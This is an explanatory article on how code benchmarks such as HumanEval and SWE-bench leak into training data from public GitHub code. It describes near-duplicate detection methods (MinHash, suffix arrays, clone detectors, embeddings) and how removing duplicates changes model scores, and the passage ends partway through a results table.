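# Overlap between training and evaluation data in benchmarks built from public code, and the limits of deduplication

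## How evaluation code gets into training data

Language models that write software learn from public code, much of it from GitHub. Many benchmarks for these models come from the same code, so evaluation items can also appear, exactly or nearly, in the training data. This is called overlap. Contamination is a broader term, which means that a model was exposed during training to evaluation items, their solutions or equivalents of them. Deduplication removes repeated items within a dataset or between two datasets. Decontamination removes from training data whatever matches a given list of benchmarks.

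Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's numerical parameters (its weights) so that it predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of a word or of code, across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a narrower set of data. A base model is a pre-trained model that a researcher starts from, often without access to its training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex by fine-tuning pre-trained models from the general-purpose GPT-3 family on 159 gigabytes of Python, collected in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories. A repository contains a project's files and the record of every change to them. The training cutoff is the date after which the developer collected no more data.

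To find out how well the model works, the developer scores it on a held-out test set, meaning data kept out of training. As *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) explains, machine learning assumes that training and test items are independent draws from the data the tool will handle in use. A code-completion tool handles new code, because a programmer who wants an existing file pastes it whole instead of retyping it. Its score is therefore useful only if the test items are new to the model. If the test set contains copies of training files, the model can score well on them from memory, and that score can be mistaken for an ability to handle new code. The right test set depends on the use, however. A tool that restores readable names to scrambled programs will process the same copied libraries repeatedly, so its test set should include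 duplicates.

### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in research on overlap.

- HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand. The model sees a function's first line and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, decide whether the answer works.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. It has 974 Python problems at entry level, 500 of them for testing, by the count in *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024). Crowd workers supplied the problems, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis.
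- CodeSearchNet pairs individual functions with their documentation, to test whether a system can find code from a description in words. Its makers scraped the pairs from open-source repositories, as they explain in *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019).
- Defects4J is a collection of real Java bugs by Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014). The first version had 357 bugs from five open-source programs, and for each one Just and colleagues supply the faulty version, the fixed version and tests that expose the fault.
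- SWE-bench asks a model to resolve a real GitHub issue, which is a bug report or a request for a feature.

Much of the later evidence concerns SWE-bench. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests check its edit. The human developer's change, called the gold patch, edits 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average. OpenAI later worked with the benchmark's makers on a revision, SWE-bench Verified,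 to deal with vague issue descriptions and tests that were too specific (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024). OpenAI has since retired SWE-bench Verified.

### Why public code is so repetitive

Public code seldom exists in only one place, so copies of a benchmark's code can remain in the training data even when the benchmark's own repositories are left out. The standard count of this duplication is *DéjàVu* (2017), by Cristina Lopes, Petr Maj and colleagues, which Máj (2023) reprints in the dissertation *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*. The team downloaded about 4.5 million GitHub projects in four languages and compared nearly 428 million files at three levels of strictness. They looked for files that were identical to the last character, files that had the same tokens once comments and spacing were removed, and files that shared at least 80% of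 their tokens.

| Language | Files | Distinct files | Distinct, ignoring comments and spacing | No near-duplicate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 60% | 56% | 30% |
| C/C++ | 61.6 million | 27% | 23% | 13% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 6% | 5% | 3% |

The four languages together had only 85 million distinct files. The abstract gives the share of copies as 70%, but the counts give about 80%, and Lopes's later slides, *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, give 79%. JavaScript, which accounts for well over half the files, raises the overall share considerably. Trivial files do not explain the result, because the proportions hardly changed when Lopes and colleagues excluded files under 50 tokens.

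Copied libraries are the largest cause of duplication. The team traced 320 heavily copied files, 80 per language, to a small number of well-known libraries and frameworks. Programmers had copied the library's source into their own projects instead of having a package manager fetch it. Libraries also contain other libraries, so one copy brings in several more. Most of the JavaScript duplication came from uploading node_modules, the folder where Node's package manager stores a project's dependencies, which GitHub advises against. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects included that folder, but those projects accounted for almost 70% of all the JavaScript files.

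Near-duplicates, files that are similar but not identical, have other origins. In samples of 20 such pairs per language, software tools had generated both files in 12 Java pairs, 14 JavaScript pairs and 17 Python pairs. All 17 Python pairs came from the web framework Django. Other pairs were successive versions of one file, such as a file from two releases of the image library libpng. The samples are tiny, but Allamanis saw much the same in other collections whose builders had already removed exact copies. The near-duplicates there included old and new versions of a file, configuration files that differ only in their settings, and boilerplate.

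*DéjàVu* also leaves out forks, which are copies of entire repositories that any GitHub user can make with one click. GitHub marks forks as such, so a collector can skip them, but two commands in Git, the version-control program GitHub uses, produce a copy with no mark. *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication* (Spinellis, Kotti and Mockus, 2020) looked for projects with shared history and listed 10.6 million that were copies of others. It also checked an existing research dataset of 1.8 million projects that already excluded forks, and found 30,095 remaining duplicates, including 2,614 copies of the Linux kernel.

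Duplication is also common in popular projects, which benchmark builders prefer. Among the 10,000 most-starred projects in each language, Lopes and colleagues found 9% duplicate files in Java, 28% in Python, 41% in C/C++ and 44% in JavaScript. These figures show that duplication is extensive and has ordinary causes, but they are nearly ten years old and cover four languages on one site, so they don't measure duplication in any present-day training set.

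### Four types of clone

Software engineers call a pair of similar code fragments a clone and sort clones into four types. The example below shows a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, followed by one rewrite for each type.

```python
# Original
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total

# Type 1: only comments, spacing or layout differ
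def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0            # running sum

    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total

# Type 2: names or literal values differ as well
def add_up(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        if v % 2 == 0:
            result += v
    return result

# Type 3: statements added, removed or changed
def add_up(values):
    result = 0
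    for v in values:
        if v is None:
            continue
        if v % 2 == 0:
            result += v
    return result

# Type 4: same behaviour, different code
def sum_even(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

The definitions come from Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues, in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*. They note that there is no agreed threshold of similarity separating Type 3 from Type 4. They replaced all names and values with placeholders, measured the share of lines two fragments had in common, and sorted the pairs into three bands: strong Type 3 (70% and above, but not identical), moderate Type 3 (50 to 70%), and a combined class of Type 3 and Type 4 (below 50%).

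A near-duplicate is a piece of code that matches another except for small edits. The term is precise only when a similarity measure and threshold are stated. Near-duplicates include Type 1 clones, most Type 2 clones and the more similar Type 3 clones. A semantic duplicate is a training item that poses or solves the same problem as a test item in different text. Semantic duplicates include Type 4 clones and reworded problem statements that contain no code.

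Common tasks produce many Type 4 clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing but are written differently. Svajlenko and colleagues searched 25,000 Java systems for methods that carry out ten everyday functions, had human judges check the candidates, and ended with six million clone pairs. The number of separate methods is far smaller, because a hundred versions of one function make 4,950 pairs. For bubble sort, a textbook sorting routine, the judges confirmed 163 methods. *DéjàVu* did not look for Type 4 clones, so its counts leave them out.

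### Routes into the training data

Evaluation code gets into training data most directly when a crawl picks up the benchmark file itself. Chen and colleagues released HumanEval on GitHub, the site from which they had drawn Codex's training data. They had collected that data in May 2020, before the release, so it could not include the file. Crawls of GitHub since the release may have picked up the file or one of the copies that people make when they put a benchmark into their own project. Even a small crawl can include a benchmark problem. *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* reports that a search of the training data for the exact wording of the test prompts found one HumanEval problem and none from the MBPP test set. Such a search misses any prompt with even one word changed, so these counts are minimums.

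A benchmark's raw material may have been public long before the benchmark existed. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason. They knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site whose problems form part of another benchmark, APPS. They conceded that writing problems by hand does not guarantee novelty. One of their problems asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and it would be surprising if 54 million repositories held no equivalent. CodeSearchNet, Defects4J and SWE-bench lack this protection because they are deliberately built from public code.

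Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, SWE-Llama, on 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 repositories, none of which was among the 12 in the test. But they started from Code Llama, a base model whose pre-training data they had not chosen, so they could exclude the test repositories only from fine-tuning.

With bug-fixing benchmarks, the date of the copy matters too. SWE-bench gives the model a repository from before the fix, while later versions of the project's files normally include the fix. A developer who downloads only the latest version of each project will therefore tend to collect the answers. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of that year, found little difference for most models, and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by producing a more recent version of the code. The comparison was weak because the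 scores were so low that they left little room for an effect to show. Claude 2, the best of the models compared, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, even when given the right files. GPT-4 resolved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but it was tested on only a quarter of the tasks.

Pull requests and release notes also describe the fix. As Máj shows, a GitHub pull request can link automatically to the issue it addresses and can include the developers' discussion, the test results and a label marking it as a fix, all of which can be collected automatically. Training on such pages exposes a model to the problem and its solution together. Release notes reveal less, perhaps only which function was at fault, but that is a substantial hint in a repository of several thousand files.

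Translated solutions are harder to detect. HumanEvalPack, which *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding* (2024) uses, extends HumanEval to six programming languages and adds tasks such as bug repair. A solution in another language may share few lines with the Python original but still contain the whole algorithm. Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, can also reproduce benchmark problems in altered form. If a developer gives a model benchmark problems and asks for more like them, some of the new exercises may be the old problems with different names and numbers. This can also happen unintentionally when the model writing the exercises was trained on the benchmark.

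### What a researcher can check

How much evaluation code a researcher can find in training data depends on their access to that data, which has four levels. At the first level, developers hold their own training corpus, so they can search it directly and, if they can afford it, retrain without the matches. Austin and colleagues had this access, and one of them, Maarten Bosma, checked the training data for duplicates of MBPP. At the second level, the corpus belongs to someone else but is public. One example is the Pile, a text collection that is 8% GitHub code. Chen and colleagues tested two models trained on it, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Outsiders can search a public corpus as thoroughly as its makers can, but they usually can't afford to retrain a large model.

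At the third level, the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data private. Researchers cannot search the data, but they can compute the probability the model assigns to each token of a test item and compare it with the probabilities for text that cannot have been in the training data. At the last level, researchers have access only to the model's written output, as Jimenez and colleagues did when they tested Claude 2 and GPT-4. They can prompt the model and study its answers. If it reproduces a long and idiosyncratic gold patch word for word, the patch was very probably in its training data. If it does not, the patch may still have been there, because a model can benefit from text it cannot reproduce.

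## How near-duplicate code is found

A researcher who can read a training corpus must still decide what counts as a match, then find the matches without comparing every test item with every training file. The methods below start with exact copies and move on to code that someone has edited, pasted into a larger file or rewritten. Looser methods find more copies, but most of them take more computation and flag more code that nobody copied. The example is a small function with two altered copies.

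```python
# Original
def load_rows(path, sep):
    rows = []
    for line in open(path):
        rows.append(line.strip().split(sep))
    return rows

# Edited copy: rstrip replaces strip
def load_rows(path, sep):
    rows = []
    for line in open(path):
        rows.append(line.rstrip().split(sep))
    return rows

# Renamed copy: two variables have new names as well
def load_rows(path, sep):
    table = []
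    for record in open(path):
        table.append(record.rstrip().split(sep))
    return table
```

### Hashing normalised files

A hash function turns a file into a short number. Identical files always get the same number and different files almost never do, so a program can find exact copies by computing one hash per file and looking for repeats. The work grows in proportion to the number of files, and the method needs no similarity threshold.

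Changing a single character changes the hash, so the program normalises the code first. Svajlenko and colleagues delete comments and reprint the code in a fixed layout to catch Type 1 clones. They also standardise literal values and identifiers (names of functions, variables and so on) to catch Type 2 clones. This makes all three versions of `load_rows` identical, but one extra statement in a copy would give it a different hash.

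Normalising names also creates false matches. If a program replaces every identifier with the same placeholder, a function that returns `self.name` and another that returns `self.age` become identical. Sajnani, Saini and colleagues (2015), in *SourcererCC*, blame this kind of normalisation for the low precision of several older clone detectors. One of them, CCFinder, compares sequences of normalised tokens, and in two earlier studies only 60 to 72% of the pairs it reported were real clones.

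Some builders of text collections hash only part of each document to find duplicates. The makers of RealNews, a collection of news articles, hashed the first 100 characters of each article and dropped the repeats. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) still flagged 13.6% of the RealNews training articles as near-duplicates. Many were the same story on several sites with slightly different formatting.

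### Comparing sets of tokens

An added statement leaves most of a file's tokens in place, so a looser test compares the tokens of two files as sets. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in their union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Allamanis collects only identifiers and literals, which leaves out the keywords and punctuation that nearly all files share. The original `load_rows` has nine distinct identifiers. The edited copy also has nine and shares eight of them, so the union has ten and the similarity is 8/10, or 0.8. The renamed copy does the same thing as the edited one, but because of two new variable names it shares only six of its nine identifiers with the original, so the union has twelve and the similarity falls to 6/12, or 0.5.

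Similarity thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 are common. Allamanis uses 0.8 for sets of tokens and 0.7 for multisets, which also count repeated tokens. Both ignore order, so a copy with its statements rearranged still matches, but so does unrelated code that uses the same names. Sajnani and colleagues had three judges check 390 pairs reported by their token-based detector, and 355 (91%) were real clones. The errors included unrelated code that called the same library, and unit tests that checked different behaviour through similar lists of assertions.

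Comparing every pair of files takes too long for large datasets, because n files make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Allamanis compared 112,000 JavaScript files, or about 6.3 billion pairs, in five hours on a 16-core machine. Ten times as many files would take a hundred times as long, about three weeks.

Sajnani and colleagues use an index to avoid most comparisons between blocks of code. They count two blocks as near-duplicates if the tokens they share make up a large enough fraction of the larger block, usually 70%. Suppose two blocks have five tokens each and the threshold is 80%, so they must share four. If the program sorts both blocks in the same order, the first two tokens of one must include at least one of the first two tokens of the other. The program puts the rarest tokens first, indexes only those, and compares two blocks only when they share an indexed token. Few blocks share a rare token,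 so few comparisons remain. The search of 250 million lines of Java took four and a half days on a desktop computer with 12 gigabytes of memory.

Thresholds for different measures are not interchangeable. Two five-token blocks that share four tokens score 0.8 by this measure but 4/6, or 0.67, by Jaccard similarity.

### MinHash with LSH

MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) finds pairs of sets with high Jaccard similarity in collections too large to compare every pair. MinHash reduces each set to a fixed number of values, and LSH uses those values to select which pairs to check.

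To compute one MinHash value, a program applies a hash function to every element of a set and keeps the smallest result. The probability that two sets get the same value equals their Jaccard similarity, s. The hash function in effect puts all the elements of both sets in a random order, so each element of the union is equally likely to come first. The two values match if that first element belongs to both sets and differ otherwise, because a set that lacks it has a later minimum. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared elements divided by the number in the union, which is s. The original `load_rows` and its edited copy share eight of the ten elements in their union, so the probability is 0.8.

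With 100 hash functions, each file gets a signature of 100 values. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates s, with a standard error of 0.04 when s is 0.8. Broder (1997) used a closely related sampling method in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* and judged 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough.

Signatures save memory but do not reduce the number of pairs to compare. In an example from the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*, a million documents make half a trillion pairs, and comparing their signatures at a microsecond per pair takes almost six days. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of these comparisons by dividing each signature into b bands of r values. Two files become a candidate pair if their signatures agree on every value in at least one band. The program finds these pairs by hashing each band and looking for repeated hashes.

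1. Two signatures agree on any one value with probability s.
2. They agree on all r values of a given band with probability s^r, so they differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r.
3. They differ somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. They agree throughout at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Suppose 100 values are split into 20 bands of five. The original and the edited copy have s = 0.8, so they agree on all five values in a given band with probability 0.8^5, about 0.33. The probability that they match in none of the 20 bands is 0.67^20, about 0.0004, so they become a candidate pair with probability 0.9996. For the original and the renamed copy, s = 0.5, so the probability of matching in a given band is 0.03 and the probability of becoming a candidate pair is 0.47.

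The program then computes the actual similarity of each candidate pair and applies the final threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it accepts the edited copy and rejects the renamed one, even in the 47% of cases in which the renamed copy becomes a candidate. More bands would not help, because the final check would still reject the renamed copy. A threshold of 0.5 would accept it, but Svajlenko and colleagues warn that code with only 50 to 70% of its syntax in common is more likely to be similar by coincidence, and most detectors avoid that range.

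Plotted against s, the candidate probability is an S-shaped curve that rises most steeply near s = (1/b)^(1/r). The table compares the setting above with the one that Lee and colleagues chose, 9,000 values in 450 bands of 20. (They use the letters b and r the other way round.)

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.186 | 0.000005 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.0004 |
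| 0.6 | 0.802 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.302 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.995 |

The larger setting needs ninety times as many values per document, but it sends far fewer dissimilar pairs to the final check. Lee and colleagues used this setting on sets of five-word sequences, and required both a Jaccard similarity and then an edit similarity above 0.8. Edit similarity is computed by dividing the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from one. The whole process used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours on C4, a collection of 360 million web pages, which is less than 1% of the energy they estimated for training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data.

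The method can also compare benchmarks with a training corpus. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the public training data of StarCoder, a family of code models, for a total of about 1.7 trillion pairs of items. They represented each item by its pairs of consecutive tokens and set the similarity threshold at 0.7. This left 6,643 pairs of items, few enough for eight experienced programmers to check by hand, with two judging each pair independently.

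### N-gram overlap and containment

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Comparing n-grams instead of single tokens takes account of order, but small edits lower the similarity more because, as Broder points out, changing one token changes every n-gram that includes it. The original `load_rows` has 37 tokens, counting punctuation, and therefore 33 runs of five. Replacing `strip` with `rstrip` changes five of these runs, which leaves 28 shared out of 38 across the two versions. The similarity is therefore 0.74, compared with 0.8 for single tokens. For the renamed copy, it is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

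The choice of n is a compromise. With a small n, unrelated files share most of their n-grams. *Finding Similar Items* recommends making n large enough that any given n-gram is unlikely to appear in any given document. For n-grams made of characters, this means an n of about five for emails and nine for research articles.

Decontamination tools often use a simpler rule and report a match whenever a training file and a test item share a run of n tokens, where n is often 13. The tool stores the benchmark's n-grams in a small table and reads the corpus once. A 13-token rule catches the edited `load_rows`, which shares a run of 26 tokens with the original, but misses the renamed copy, whose longest shared run is nine.

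Jaccard similarity fails to detect a short test function inside a long training file. Suppose someone pastes `load_rows` unchanged into a file, bringing it to 2,000 tokens. The file contains all 33 of the function's five-token runs, but it has 1,996 runs in total. If they are all distinct, the similarity is 33/1,996, or less than 0.02. With 20 bands of five, the chance that the two become a candidate pair is then about one in 40 million. The Jaccard similarity of two sets cannot exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, so at a threshold of 0.8, a test item cannot match a file with more than 1.25 times as many distinct elements.

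Broder's containment measure solves this by dividing by the size of the test item alone:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For `load_rows` in the long file, containment is 33/33, or 1. However, containment is harder to estimate from small samples, because the sample has to grow with the document. Broder's way of limiting the sample size gives poor estimates when a very short document is contained in a much longer one. The alternative is to split the training files into functions first and compare function with function, as Sajnani and colleagues do.

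A variant measures containment in the whole corpus at once. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) takes every ten-token run of a test item and flags the item if at least 80% of the runs have a match somewhere in the corpus. The matching runs need not come from the same document, so an item made of common phrases can reach 80% even if no document contains it.

Very short items cause false matches under all of these measures, because a few common names or phrases can make up the whole item. Two functions whose only identifiers are `self`, `name`, `value` and `result` have a Jaccard similarity of 1 on identifiers, whatever they do. A two-line function may consist entirely of token runs that occur in thousands of files, which gives it a containment of 1 in each of them. Programmers also write the same short function independently, so such a match shows that the answer was in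 the training data but not that anyone copied the benchmark.

Most tools set a minimum size for the code they compare. Allamanis leaves out files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, and Sajnani and colleagues skip functions of fewer than six lines. For their largest search, they raised the minimum to ten lines because a six-line minimum might have produced too many clones. Tools with a minimum size miss any duplicates below it, and the solutions to many benchmark problems are only a few lines long.

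### Suffix arrays for long shared passages

A suffix array can be used to find long passages that occur more than once, no matter how large the surrounding files are. Lee and colleagues join all the documents into one sequence and sort its suffixes. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end, so the suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other, as with "ana" and "anana", which both begin with the repeated "ana". Comparing each suffix with the next, in one pass through the sorted list, finds every repeated passage above a chosen length.

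They set that length at 50 tokens. Repeats of fewer than ten tokens were common in their English collections, and they found no false matches when they inspected those of 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe. The suffix array for the 350 gigabytes of C4 took up 1.5 terabytes and just under 12 hours to build on a machine with 96 cores and 768 gigabytes of memory. Finding and removing the repeats then took less than an hour.

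A single changed token splits a match in two, so a copy with an edit every 40 tokens is missed when the threshold is 50. Even an exact copy of `load_rows` is missed, because the function has only 37 tokens. In one collection of single sentences, 90% of the documents had fewer than 50 tokens and so could not match. Boilerplate causes false matches between otherwise unrelated documents. One passage about downloading wallpaper occurs 40,340 times in C4, and in code a standard licence notice can exceed 50 tokens and appear at the top of thousands of unrelated files.

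MinHash and suffix arrays find some of the same duplicates. Of the C4 documents that Lee and colleagues removed with MinHash, 77% also contained an exact 50-token match. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a pipeline that uses both, removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash and then deleting repeated passages with suffix arrays. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a multilingual collection whose team began with SimHash, which gives similar texts hashes that differ in only a few bits. SimHash ignores the order of its n-grams, and long documents tended to look alike, so for documents of more than 6,000 characters the team used suffix arrays to find long shared passages instead. Deleting only the shared passage from source code could leave a file that no longer runs, so it is safer to drop the whole function or file.

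Once a suffix array exists, a researcher can search it for any test item. Yoneda and colleagues built an improved version for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens. The index took 54 hours to build and takes up 21.6 terabytes, including the text. In their tests, 95% of exact searches finished within about a third of a millisecond.

### Clone detectors that use syntax trees

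A parser converts code into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the code nest, such as a function call inside an assignment inside a loop. Renaming a variable or changing the layout does not change the tree's shape. The detector Deckard counts the nodes of each kind in each part of a tree and groups parts with similar counts. NiCad uses a parser to extract functions and reprint them in a standard form, then compares them line by line.

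Sajnani and colleagues compared both with their own token-based detector, SourcererCC, on eight million clone pairs from Java projects. They required 85% similarity for Deckard and 70% for the other two. The table gives the percentage of known clones that each tool found.

| Clones | SourcererCC (tokens) | Deckard (trees) | NiCad (parsed lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Type 2 | 98 | 58 | 100 |
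| Type 3, at least 90% similar | 93 | 62 | 100 |
| Type 3, 70 to 90% similar | 61 | 31 | 95 |
| Type 3, 50 to 70% similar | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Type 3 or 4, under 50% similar | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Deckard probably failed on Type 1 clones because its parser was built for an older version of Java, not because it uses syntax trees. In a separate test on artificial clones in C, it found about 70% of them. SourcererCC, unlike NiCad, does not normalise names. Among clones with 70 to 90% similarity, it found only 48% of those between different projects, while NiCad found 93%. Within one project, where programmers tend to keep the same names, SourcererCC found 86% and NiCad found 99%. Overlap with a benchmark often involves copies in other projects, so the 48% figure is the relevant one for SourcererCC. None of the three tools finds many clones below 70% similarity.

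Parsing and normalising take time. On a million lines of code, SourcererCC took a minute and a half, NiCad four minutes and Deckard over an hour. On ten million lines, SourcererCC took about half an hour and NiCad nearly 12 hours. NiCad would not run on 100 million lines, and Deckard ran out of memory on the larger inputs. Normalisation can also lower precision. An earlier study with artificial clones found that NiCad's precision was 89 to 96%, but Sajnani and colleagues thought it could fall to around 60%, depending on the settings.

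Parsers also can't process every file. The one Allamanis used for JavaScript could process only 112,000 of the 150,000 files in a collection. Zhou and colleagues decided against clone detectors for their benchmark search partly because SWE-bench contains issue reports in English as well as code. Many effective detectors are also machine-learning models that need training examples, and Zhou and colleagues had no examples of matches between benchmarks and training corpora.

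### Embeddings followed by a judge model

Semantic duplicates may share almost no text or structure with the test item, so a search for them has to compare meaning. It can do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search usually has three steps.

1. Compute an embedding for every training document and every test item.
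2. For each test item, retrieve the training documents with the most similar embeddings, for example the top ten.
3. Ask a language model, the judge, whether each retrieved document poses or solves the same problem as the test item.

Embedding the corpus takes a lot of compute, because a neural network has to process all of it. Judging the retrieved documents takes much less, since ten documents for each of HumanEval's 164 problems make only 1,640 pairs to judge. Similarity scores from different embedding models are not comparable, so there is no standard threshold. Retrieving a fixed number of documents per problem avoids having to choose one.

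The judge can only assess what the second step retrieves. If a long file contains one relevant function, the embedding mostly reflects the rest of the file and the search may miss it, which is the containment problem again. The search also tends to retrieve documents on the same topic, such as a different exercise about sorting, which the judge has to reject. The judge's verdicts depend on how the researcher words the question, especially on whether problems with the same method but different numbers count as the same.

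Yoneda and colleagues offer a compromise between exact search and embeddings of whole documents. Their program keeps the order of the words but accepts words with similar embeddings, so a search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympics silver medalist". They checked 2,564 items from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338 items, and the looser search flagged another 36. They read those 36 and found that 29 were real matches. In 11 of the 29, the corpus had the same problem with different numbers. One was an algebra problem about finding the larger of two numbers from their sum and difference, and the corpus had a version with other values, followed by the solution. The corpus is English web text, so the result may not carry over to code. The program works word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

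### From matching pairs to groups

Whichever method finds the pairs, a developer who wants to keep one copy of each file has to collect them into groups. The quick way is to put A, B and C in one group if A matches B and B matches C, but A and C may not be similar. Broder gives the example of a paper that goes through many drafts. Each draft is roughly the same as the one before, but version 100 is probably quite far from version 1. According to a post on the programming blog Made of Bugs, this lack of transitivity is one reason approximate deduplication is harder to reason about than exact matching.

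The worked example can be extended into a chain of versions that starts with a function of nine identifiers and replaces one of them with a new name at each step. Neighbouring versions share eight of the ten identifiers they have between them, so they match at 0.8. Versions two steps apart share seven of eleven (0.64), and after nine steps the first and last versions have no identifier in common. Transitive grouping still puts all ten versions in one group, so a developer who keeps only one of them discards code that does not resemble it.

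How often this happens is unclear. Allamanis assumed transitivity for speed and found that doing so did not harm accuracy. He inspected 200 random pairs of reported duplicates, and all were correct. Lee and colleagues also group documents by chains of matches. Most of their groups in C4 contained only two documents, but the largest had 250,933. A group that large could result from chaining or from a website that generates its pages from one template.

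Broder suggests comparing each new document with a representative of each existing group rather than with any member, which limits the drift. A researcher who only wants to clean a test set does not need groups and can remove just the items that directly match a training file.

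## Removing copies from a dataset split and re-scoring models

A researcher who has both the training set and the test set can measure the effect of overlap directly by finding the copies and scoring the model on the test set with and without them. Allamanis ran this experiment on models that complete, name and document code. Other researchers have since run versions of it on tools that find passwords left in source code and on tools that detect or repair security flaws. Removing the copies barely changes some scores and lowers others by four-fifths.

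### How copies distort a score

Allamanis distinguishes three kinds of duplicates. In-train duplicates are copies within the training set, and they make the model give extra weight to whatever they repeat. In-test duplicates are copies within the test set, so the same answer counts several times. Cross-set duplicates have a copy in each set, so the model has already trained on the test file or something very close to it.

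A score is usually an average over all the items in a test set. Suppose the set has |D| items, of which only |X| are distinct. The duplication factor, d = (|D| − |X|) / |D|, is the share of surplus copies, and the measured score is

measured score = (1 − d) × (average over the distinct items) + d × β

where β is the average over the surplus copies alone. Take a test set of eight distinct files, of which the model predicts four correctly, for a score of 50%. Now add a second copy of two of the files it gets right. The set has ten files, d is 0.2 and β is 1, so the measured score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60%. The model is the same as before. If the extra copies had been of files it gets wrong, the score would have fallen to 40%.

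In-test duplicates can therefore raise or lower a score, though in Allamanis's experiments they made little difference on average. Cross-set duplicates nearly always raise it, since the model may get a file right only because it was trained on a copy. The formula does not capture this effect because it holds the model's answer on each file fixed and accounts only for how often that answer is counted.

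### Duplicates in ten datasets

Allamanis looked for duplicates in ten public datasets used to train models of code. His detector compares files by the Jaccard similarity of their identifiers and literals, with the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7 given earlier. The makers of all ten datasets had already taken steps to remove exact copies. The last column gives the share of test items that would have a near-duplicate in the training set if 60% of the items were randomly assigned to training.

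| Dataset | Items (thousands) | Surplus copies, d | Test items with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concode (Java methods) | 229 | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| Python docstrings v2 (functions) | 195 | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | 1,854 | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| JavaScript-150k | 112 | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Python Autocomplete (functions) | 70 | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| Java-Large | 1,863 | 20.2% | 24.1% |
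| C#-19 | 28 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Python docstrings v1 (functions) | 105 | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Python-150k | 126 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Java-Small | 80 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The last column is higher than d because d leaves out one member of each group of duplicates, while any member in the test set can have a copy in training. Concode has by far the most duplication, and its items are single methods rather than whole files. Allamanis suspects that the file-level datasets would also show more duplication if split into functions. Many benchmarks, including HumanEval and CodeSearchNet, consist of single functions.

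### Scores with and without the copies

For the main experiment, Allamanis trained a small neural network on JavaScript-150k to predict the next token from the ones before it. He left the duplicates in the training set, as most researchers had done, and scored the network on two versions of the test set, one with cross-set duplicates and one with no duplicates at all. He made the same comparison for four published systems. Code2vec suggests method names, JsNice suggests variable names, PHOG completes code, and a translation model writes a function's documentation. The last column of the table gives the score on the clean test set after retraining without duplicates.

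| System and measure | With copies | Without copies | Relative change | Retrained without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, accuracy on all tokens | 55.1 | 49.1 | −11% | 49.2 |
| Neural network, accuracy on identifiers | 17.7 | 8.6 | −51% | 8.3 |
| PHOG, accuracy on identifiers | 61.4 | 48.9 | −20% | 49.1 |
| PHOG, accuracy on string literals | 43.9 | 25.6 | −42% | 24.5 |
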